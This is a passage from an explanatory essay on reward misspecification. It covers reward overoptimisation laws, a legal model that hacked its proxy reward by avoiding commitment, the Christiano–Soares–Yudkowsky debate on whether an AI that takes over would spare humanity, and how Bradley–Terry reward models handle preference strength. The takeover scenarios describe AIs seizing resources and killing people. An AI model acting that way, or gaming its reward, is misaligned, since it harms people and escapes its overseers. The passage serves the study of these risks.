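where $M$ is now the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The idea behind it is a selection problem. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ answers lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. A divergence of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers, but $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ of them. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

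To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, against 57.1 per cent for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that the ceiling rises slowly with more data. If the formula is right, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about 40 per cent. The experiment used no human judges, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy.

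This law describes the peak, and there is less evidence about the descent. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a steep descent in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out items fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The model had learned to get more reward by not committing to an answer. Performance got worse on all 16 legal tasks. Three checkpoints are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but accuracy fell within the first tenth of training.

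Optimising a flawed reward does not always make true performance rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), which found that true performance can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation increases. Developers cannot avoid the problem by removing the separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines under direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

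The most pessimistic result concerns agents far more capable than any of these. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare acting at random with pursuing a random objective very competently. A robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something that people cannot live in. They then ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain to keep a capable agent's performance above some safe level $v$. On a scale where 0 is worthless and 1 is ideal, their lower bound is

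$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

where $q$ is roughly the performance of an agent with an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The bound grows as $p$ shrinks because the reward must identify many acceptable outcomes in case most of them prove unattainable.

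With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is laborious but possible. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a reward might have to cover millions or billions of them. The argument that a safe reward is impractical depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured. The main theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets an agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

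### When leaving something out does less harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on the goods competing for resources. If the fourth good were made from something useless for the other three, an agent would have no reason to divert that resource. If the fourth good were a by-product of the other three, the agent would increase it even without a reward.

Limited optimisation can also prevent the damage. The recommender system, for example, would avoid it by stopping when its total reached 20. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information about people's preferences a reward is allowed to contain, some reward within that limit, optimised to some degree, does better than acting without information. Developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or adding a KL penalty. The theorem shows that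 a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but it gives no method for finding it. A tight limit also prevents some of the good that a capable agent could do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to make the robot leave unmentioned attributes exactly as they are. Suppose the four goods start at 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, true utility is logarithmic, and the reward mentions only the first three. This starting point is as good as 88.5 units divided evenly among all four goods. Under the remedy, the robot keeps the fourth good at 40 and divides the other 60 units evenly among the first three, which is as good as 95.1 units divided evenly among all four. Every gain in reward is now a gain in true utility. However, it is hard to get a robot to leave alone things that nobody has listed. The penalties on side effects described earlier try to do this indirectly.

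Their other remedy is to keep changing the reward so that it always covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the ones people currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and people update the reward before conditions change much. But if the reward could cover only two of the four goods, the guarantee could end when the goods reach 20, 20, 20 and 40. If the robot might be wasteful, it could destroy a great deal of a good left out of the reward for a tiny gain in reward, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

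Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each stage, people name the most and least sensitive goods, and the robot changes only those. In the example, it first trades between the goods at 10 and 40 units, bringing both to 25, then does the same with the goods at 20 and 30, so that all four end at 25. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, similarly recommends that agents keep learning about the reward as they act, particularly before decisions that could do great harm if they have misunderstood it.

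This works only if the robot acts slowly enough for people to respond and does not prevent them from changing its reward. People must also notice which good has become scarce. That may be hard for a good like community well-being, which the recommender system's designers left out because they could not easily measure it.

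## Would a powerful AI spare humanity if it cared slightly?

The difference between a tiny weight and none matters most in arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human goals gain control of the world. Paul Christiano thinks such systems might well care about people slightly, and that this might be enough to keep people alive. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AIs probably won't care in a way that helps.

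The argument began with an AI that does not care about people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that such an AI would destroy humanity if more resources helped it towards its goals. Living things contain energy that it could burn. If it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, Earth would freeze. It might also kill people to stop them from building a competing superintelligence. Earth's small size would not protect it, because an indifferent AI can use up both the Sun and Earth.

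Christiano objected in the comments that the real question is whether an AI would be perfectly indifferent to human survival. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the gain.

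### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean an agent's willingness to spend resources helping existing weak agents get what they want. He measures it as a share of the agent's resources. People kill cows for meat, but they would not kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit, and they care a little whether actual cows get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents. A trillionth of humanity's income is only about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that most societies would pay far more than that to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they doubt exist.

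Soares accepts that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. So Christiano asks why anyone should be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than humans, the one intelligent species we have observed.

One species is a small sample, and people may tend to think their own peculiarities are common. Christiano agrees that this would undermine an argument that AIs will love art because humans do, since people ask about art only because they love it. But any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would kill it.

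He also argues that messy preferences make some kindness likely. Suppose an AI's preferences have $n$ independent parts, and each part has a probability $q$ of being kind. The chance that at least one part is kind is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 1 per cent for ten parts and 63 per cent for a thousand. With $q$ at 1 in a million, it gives 0.1 per cent for a thousand parts. The formula supports Christiano only if kindness is not too rare among the preferences that training produces, and if the parts are independent. The same formula applies equally to spite. Christiano replies that spite probably brings an AI little benefit in training, though a critic noted that training AIs to compete with one another might change this.

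Yudkowsky thinks we can learn little from the human example, because human kindness had many particular causes. People needed to trade favours, for instance, and used empathy to understand one another. Christiano sees no reason to think these conditions favoured kindness unusually strongly. He adds that if many separate causes each contribute a little, their total should vary less from one kind of mind to another than a single cause would. With ten independent causes of equal size, the variation relative to the average is about a third of what it would be with one. AIs may also have their own causes of kindness, since they learn by imitating people and developers reward them for appearing kind.

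Training would remove this kindness only if it put the AI at a disadvantage. Christiano thinks selection against very small amounts of kindness is negligible, but he accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if, as it grew more capable, developers kept training it on cases where kindness was a serious handicap.

He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and said that society should strongly avoid one. He expects most of the danger to come from causes other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might grab resources in a hurry, a weak AI might kill people to win control, and an AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. His estimate also allows for AIs sparing people in the hope of being rewarded by other powerful agents, so it isn't a direct estimate of how likely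 kindness is.

### Many ways to spend a small budget

Soares first replies that "satisfying people's preferences" could mean many things. The AI might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. An AI that satisfied a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Or it might set aside a trillionth of its resources for granting people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the wishes they made.

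Soares also thinks the AI may spend a small budget on something close to human welfare that it likes better. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become beings who understand friendship. Suppose an AI values a world of contented people at 1 and a world of people it has redesigned at 1.01, and it has room for only one. It will choose the redesigned people, and with a larger budget it will make more of them. Christiano could answer that the AI might create both worlds if they took few enough resources, but Soares doubts it would.

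Soares doubts that humans are kind in the sense that Christiano needs, because human concern for other creatures comes with a wish to change them. If people met a young alien civilisation, he thinks they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of granting its desires.

Christiano thinks this misdescribes how ordinary people help. If the creatures hated the proposed help, most people would try something else. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence, and an AI could avoid killing people without first working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested that the AI could start even more simply, by giving people some resources and leaving them alone.

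Soares answered that consent at each step isn't enough. People's preferences are not very consistent, so they might approve of every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. For example, many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power.

This last argument seems to give more reason to think that a future could go badly than that everyone would die, because a society can misuse its freedom and still survive. Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but alter them. He thought Christiano's argument might support at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of that outcome, and he was unsure whether his confidence in human extinction exceeded 90 per cent.

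### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the claim, made by some advocates of faster AI development, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth intercepts about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of $170 billion, then the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77.18. In Yudkowsky's view, the AI would not leave the gap just because the loss is small, as Arnault will not send you $77.18 just because he can easily afford it.

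Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 per cent of his fortune and more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. But those donations would come to about a cent for each person on Earth, and Arnault chooses where they go. Even if he spent his fortune on random things, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases and would never make most of the possible ones.

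Yudkowsky explained that he meant the analogy narrowly. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. On this reading the argument succeeds, because an AI that is indifferent to people won't spare them just because it could do so with a tiny share of the solar system's resources. But the smallness of that share doesn't show that the AI is indifferent. If it cares slightly about people, it is more likely to spare them the less it has to give up, and Yudkowsky's own figure for that is very small.

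Humanity may also be in a better position than a stranger asking for money. People already exist, so an AI that takes over has to do something with them, and they are asking only to keep what they have. The opposing view is that the AI could have many other candidates for its generosity, including earlier AIs, and that people have been far from generous to other species.

How much an AI could do for humanity with a trillionth of its energy depends on how much energy it controls. If it controls only the Sun, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take about 450 trillionths of its energy, so one trillionth could not keep the planet in sunlight. It could still keep people alive in shelters. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, or 48 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. If the AI controls 100 billion stars as bright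 as the Sun, a trillionth of its energy is a tenth of one star's output, which is over 200 million times the sunlight that Earth receives.

If the AI didn't care about humans, trade would not necessarily save them. By the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But as Yudkowsky points out, this doesn't guarantee that a worker produces as much as it takes to keep them alive. For example, many horses were slaughtered after cars replaced them.

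His argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. He expects this because training for difficult tasks favours persistence, and because an AI with a hundred different wants will probably have at least one that it can always satisfy a little better with more energy. This has the same form as Christiano's argument about messy preferences. The more parts an AI's preferences have, the more likely it is that one of them is kind and that another can never get enough. If the AI adds the parts up, the insatiable one may take everything and leave the kind one with nothing, as happened to the small goal with constant returns. If the parts bargain instead, the kind one may keep a small share.

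### Part of human values, or all of them at a low weight

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two kinds of AI in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One kind has all human values but gives them little weight. The other has only some of those values, or distorted versions of them. They think that people who hope for slight kindness usually imagine the first kind, but that training is much more likely to produce the second.

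If $A$ stands for the AI's other goals and $V$ for everything that people value, the AI with the whole of human values maximises

$$A + \varepsilon V$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small weight. It has little to spend on people, but it spends that little as they would wish. The other AI maximises $A + V'$, where $V'$ resembles $V$ but lacks something or contains something extra. Raising the weight on $V'$ doesn't repair it. As with a reward that covers three goods out of four, the AI may neglect the missing part completely.

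Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might find the best possible day and make people repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could instil every other value could probably instil that one too.

Values can also interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might want to edit them. Even a concern for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, because they are the most numerous animals. Or it might copy everyone's minds into a computer and leave them there, where the first person to master the system might become a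 permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show how hard it is to give an AI the right kind of concern. Christiano's kind AI doesn't need to share every human value, because it can find out what people want. Someone can help a neighbour who loves opera without liking opera themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers might one day build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to achieve, without anyone having to list human values. They doubt that current training methods can do this reliably, especially while companies are racing one another. They also warn that an AI's good behaviour today may reveal little about what it would do with far more options.

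### Competition between AIs

Even if the first powerful AIs cared slightly about people, their successors might not. AIs will build other AIs, and those best at gaining resources will multiply. Concern for people doesn't help with gaining resources, so it could disappear over many generations.

One reply is that selection acts on what AIs do. An AI that cares slightly about people can see that it will lose everything if it falls behind, so it can behave just like a ruthless rival until its position is secure. Helping people all along would also put it at very little disadvantage. If it gives people a trillionth of its resources in each generation, then after a thousand generations it will have only about a billionth less than a rival that gives them nothing.

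An AI would lose far more by delaying its expansion. Suppose two AIs are racing to expand and each doubles its resources every month. If one waits a month to keep Earth habitable, it will have half as much as its rival for as long as the doubling continues. Without a rival, it would lose only a tiny part of a future lasting billions of years. This is why Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Rapid industrial growth could also make people harder to keep alive. If factories heated the planet until the oceans boiled, people would need elaborate shelters, which might take more resources than a slightly kind AI would give up.

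So whether kindness survives depends on how soon AIs can make reliable agreements with one another. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would make long resource wars unlikely. On this point, the scenario he expects is better for people than the one Christiano expects, although Soares is more pessimistic overall.

Conflict with humans raises a similar problem. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks misaligned AIs may care at least a bit about keeping people alive, but that killing large numbers of them might make a takeover more likely to succeed. John Clark Levin (2026) thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth, because they would fight back. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

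### Concern that harms people

Slight concern could also be worse than none. *Pessimistic Shard Theory* builds on shard theory, which holds that learned values consist of many separate pieces, each active in certain situations. The paper argues that an AI might care enough about people to keep them alive but not enough to let them flourish. Its human example is a family that insists on keeping a dying parent alive but won't give up work or leisure to look after them, so the parent suffers in a poor institution.

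In the comments, the essay's author imagines a superintelligence that wants to prevent deaths, make diamonds and gain power. It removes everyone's arms and legs, because this frees resources for the other two goals and stops people from getting into fights or jumping off bridges. The AI keeps everyone alive but doesn't care whether anyone is happy.

Readers replied that the human examples mostly involve people who misjudge the consequences of their actions, and that a better-informed agent would do this less often. They added that such an advanced AI could end hunger and disease, so the world might still be better on balance even if the AI refused to let people die. The author answered that the AI would have other uses for the resources.

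The superintelligence in this example only wants people to stay alive. If it had the kindness that Christiano describes, it would want them to get what they want, and it would leave their limbs alone. The example shows how dangerous it would be to train an AI to value survival alone. It also explains why a participant in the debate with Christiano said that, for selfish reasons, he might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone.

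### What the two sides disagree about

The mathematical meaning of "slight" concern is still disputed. Suppose an AI must give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare Earth. If it values each galaxy at 1 and human survival at 0.01, it prefers that people live when nothing else is at stake, but it will kill them for the galaxy. A critic of Greenblatt's notes argued that slight concern works like this by default, and that an AI would need some further feature, such as diminishing returns or a taste for variety, before it gave humanity a small share of resources. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, however much that is in absolute terms. Both are right about the arithmetic, but Greenblatt's definition assumes the willingness that the critic thinks needs explaining, so the remaining question is which kind of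 preference training will produce.

That question about training is the hardest to settle with present evidence. Language models learn from text in which people are sometimes kind and sometimes cruel, and further training then rewards helpfulness. Christiano's supporters think this is likely to produce at least slight kindness. Sceptics answer that a model can understand kindness and behave kindly without valuing it, and that later training towards other goals could change what it values. Evolution and culture produced kindness in humans, but we can't infer from this how often gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, will produce it.

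The two sides also disagree about what counts as sparing people. Soares does not think an AI spares humanity by building an improved imitation of it, and he thinks most people would regard the destruction of their bodies as death even if a copy of their brain later ran on a computer. Christiano agrees that this distinction matters if the AI spends only a trillionth of its resources on people, but he doesn't think people would have to die if it spends a billionth.

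Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" would keep its meaning if an AI thought about it for long enough. Many people stopped caring about the gods in the sky when they came to see the world differently, and they didn't feel that they had betrayed their values. An AI might likewise stop caring about human preferences. Greenblatt replied that even after long reflection, most people would still want to keep alive anyone who wished to live. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would avoid any reflection that it expected to destroy that kindness. Habryka answered that the AI could find each step of its reflection reasonable and still reach a conclusion that would horrify people.

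## How reward models learn the strength of a human preference

How strongly, if at all, an AI comes to care about something in training depends partly on what the training signal contains. For chatbots, much of that signal comes from people who read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Their choice shows which answer they prefer, but not how strongly. To turn choices into numerical rewards, developers have to assume something about why people choose as they do.

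### From choices to scores

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then use human preferences to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well. Any information about the strength of people's preferences has to enter in the second step.

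A typical preference dataset contains two answers to each prompt, one that a rater preferred and one that they rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters don't have to give any answer an absolute score. It also warns that their judgements are not ground truth, because reasonable people may disagree and a rater may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Developers connect this number to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

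$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher than the other, people should choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these percentages.

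Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer is ahead by 3, and 3.05 when it is behind by 3. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down. The push is as strong as the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, so a comparison that the model already predicts well has little effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

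Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, and six choose A. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives A, and let the gap be A's score minus the other answer's score. Training on the six choices of A raises the gap in proportion to $6(1-p)$, and training on the other four lowers it in proportion to $4p$. These effects balance when $p = 0.6$, so the gap settles at $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If nine of the ten choose A, it settles at $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. If all ten choose A, no finite gap is large enough, so its size depends on when training stops and on what the model has learned from other comparisons.

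### What a score gap measures

A gap of 2.20 is more than five times a gap of 0.41, but the people in the nine-to-one case need not care five times as much, because the gap reflects how often people agree. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

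A reward gap of zero is just as ambiguous. It could mean that no rater cares which answer they get, or that half of them strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

Agreement can still carry some information about strength. Someone who slightly prefers tea may sometimes pick coffee, whereas someone who hates coffee almost never will. If developers could ask one person the same question many times, they could use the frequency of each choice to help estimate the strength of the preference. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain a single comparison of any two answers. The reward model has to estimate the frequency from choices about similar answers, often by other people.

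The gap also depends on how developers collect the data. One common method is to sample several answers to a prompt and treat the best as the preferred one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that if $N$ is the number of answers sampled, the learned gap between answers $y$ and $y'$ is

$$N \ln \frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a correction}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of sampled answers that rank no higher than $y$. For answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the main term is 1.6 when $N$ is 4 and 6.5 when $N$ is 16. Nobody's opinion of the two answers has changed.

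### A mild majority and a strong minority

The difference between agreement and strength matters most when people disagree. Suppose six people prefer A to B by 1 unit each, and four prefer B to A by 10 units each. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. But people would gain 40 units in total from B and 6 from A.

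*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but greatly harms those who need the money.

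They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that averages an answer's chances of beating each of the others. The majority's favourite always ranks first when there are only two answers, but with more, the ranking also depends on which other answers are included. Suppose the ten people also compare both answers with a third answer, C. Six rank them A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70 per cent, so B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

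In this example, C happens to help the minority with the strong preference because it falls between B and A in their ranking. A Borda count gives an answer a point for every alternative it beats, so a large difference in utility has more influence when many alternatives fall within it. The number of alternatives is only a rough substitute for strength of preference, because ten nearly identical answers can fit within a tiny difference in utility.

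Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model generally ranks answers by average utility if the hidden differences between people affect every answer in the same random way, with no answer more divisive than another. Without such a condition, no algorithm that learns only from comparisons can always recover that ranking, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous, since a chatbot might then cater to a small group of fanatics.

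Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on all the pairs is not given the criterion used for each. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

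The researchers then trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. The range widens when the data contain conflicting judgements. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the better of two versions scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4 per cent of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary reward model. This seems a sensible precaution when some answers may be dangerous. It would help the Pell Grant students less, because a cautious score could also count against an answer that most users find slightly annoying.

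### How much average utility can be lost

The result for the ten people assumes that they never choose the answer they like less. If they sometimes do, the mild majority loses some influence. Suppose each person chooses A with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is how much they prefer A to B and $\beta$ is how consistently they act on their preferences. At $\beta = 1$, the six choose A 73 per cent of the time and the four almost always choose B. A then wins only 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks B higher. It ranks A higher once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.6. More reliable raters can therefore make the ranking worse, because their choices contain less information about how strong their preferences are.

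Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With utilities between 0 and 1, and one comparison from each person, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee a distortion below

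$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.1 at $\beta = 1$, 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5 at $\beta = 10$.

Their proof constructs a population whose choices don't show which answer is best. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and there are 1,000 people. Answer A is worth 1 to 48 of them, who get nothing from any other answer. The other 952 get nothing from A and 0.01 from every other answer. The 48 nearly always choose A, while the 952 choose it 47.5 per cent of the time because they hardly care. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. On average, A is worth 0.048 and each of the others 0.0095, a fivefold difference that even unlimited comparisons would not reveal.

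Training with a Bradley–Terry reward model can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that if nothing keeps the language model near its starting point, the distortion is at least roughly $\beta$ for large $\beta$ and at most about $\beta^2/4$. If training limits how far the model can move, as the KL penalty does, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

The exponential case has three answers, A, B and C. Suppose that $\beta$ is again 10 and that 9,998 people in 10,000 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The other two value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which almost always wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because two people strongly prefer it, so the reward model scores B above A. If the language model starts out almost never giving C, and the penalty keeps it from changing much, it can effectively give only A or B.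 It gives B, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average.

In this case the reward model gives too much weight to a strong minority, whereas with the ten people it gave too little. So developers can't fix the scores just by favouring minorities. Gölz and colleagues recommend an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model within the same limit. This method guarantees the lowest distortion possible. These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much utility real chatbots lose. They also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and a Bradley–Terry fit produces the ranking.

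### Asking people how much better an answer is

Developers can ask raters how strong their preferences are. Meta did this for its Llama 2 models in 2023, with four labels from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". It experimented with subtracting a margin of 0, 1, 2 or 3 from the gap between the two answers' scores before computing the loss, so that a stronger preference required a wider gap to reach the same loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two other methods. One multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, as NVIDIA did with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for its HelpSteer2 data. The other turns each label into a probability that the answer is preferred, such as 75 per cent for "slightly better" and 95 per cent for "significantly better".

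These methods treat disagreement differently. The table shows the result of each method for the ten people, assuming that the six say "slightly better" and the four use the strongest label.

| Method | Numbers for the two labels | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | none | A | 0.41 |
| Margins | 1 and 3 | A | 0.40 |
| Probabilities | 75% and 95% | B | 0.12 |
| Weights | 1 and 3 | B | 0.69 |
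| Weights | 1 and 10 | B | 1.90 |

Margins hardly help here, because one comparison can push the scores with a force of at most 1, however far the gap falls short of its margin. A would still be ahead by 0.31 even if the four had an enormous margin. With the four's margin unchanged, B would have been ahead by 0.48 if the six had said "negligibly better", which has a margin of 0. Weights work like extra votes, so four people with a weight of 3 outvote six with a weight of 1.

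The last row uses weights from INF-ORM, an earlier reward model for which GPT-4o judged how much better one answer was than the other. A "slightly better" answer got a weight of 1, a "better" one 3 and a "much better" one 10. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same three numbers but bases them on quality grades. Two answers with the same grade get a weight of 1, two with adjacent grades get 3, and a good answer paired with a bad one gets 10. The weights of 1 and 10 happen to match the true strengths in the example. In practice, nobody knows whether a much better answer is worth three slight improvements or ten, and developers generally pick the numbers by hand. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equally spaced margins by default.

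Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the spacing from the data. Their method places thresholds along the range of possible score gaps and adjusts them during training, together with the scores. If the thresholds were at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a gap of 2 would best match "better" and a gap of 4 "much better". A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 would mean that the answers are about equally good, so training can use ties too.

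The researchers tested the method on three language models and two datasets. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact strength label 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. The best results from older methods, after the researchers fitted thresholds to their scores, were 16.1 and 48.7 per cent. The new method was less clearly better at the usual task of picking the preferred answer. Its main version had the highest average in three of six tests on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, and in four of six on a harder one called RM-Bench.

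*ResponseRank* (2025) reports a similarly small benefit. Its dataset, MultiPref, records whether each preference was clear or slight. Using those labels raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance ($p = 0.414$). The researchers also tried response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they care more, but these did not help. Raters also had to answer several other questions about each pair, which may have obscured any pattern in the times.

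*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent public dataset with graded labels, contains 40,476 comparisons on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better). Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the previous best. We cannot tell how much of this gain came from the strength labels, because the data were also larger, more varied and from more specialised raters.

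Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2. This improves consistency, but it can remove the strong preferences the scale was meant to capture. Suppose three raters find the first answer slightly better (−1) and two find the second much better (+3). The average of all five is +0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for the second answer. The filter keeps only the three mild judgements, so the label is −1. When the average rounds to zero, Wang and colleagues record a tie but leave the pair out of reward-model training.

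Different raters may also mean different things by the same label. One company's raters handled the general, science and coding questions and mostly chose 2 in one direction or the other. Another company's raters handled the multilingual questions, and their labels cluster around zero. The two companies may have trained their raters differently, or the multilingual questions may have been easier, so that the answers differed less.

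### Putting a price on a better answer

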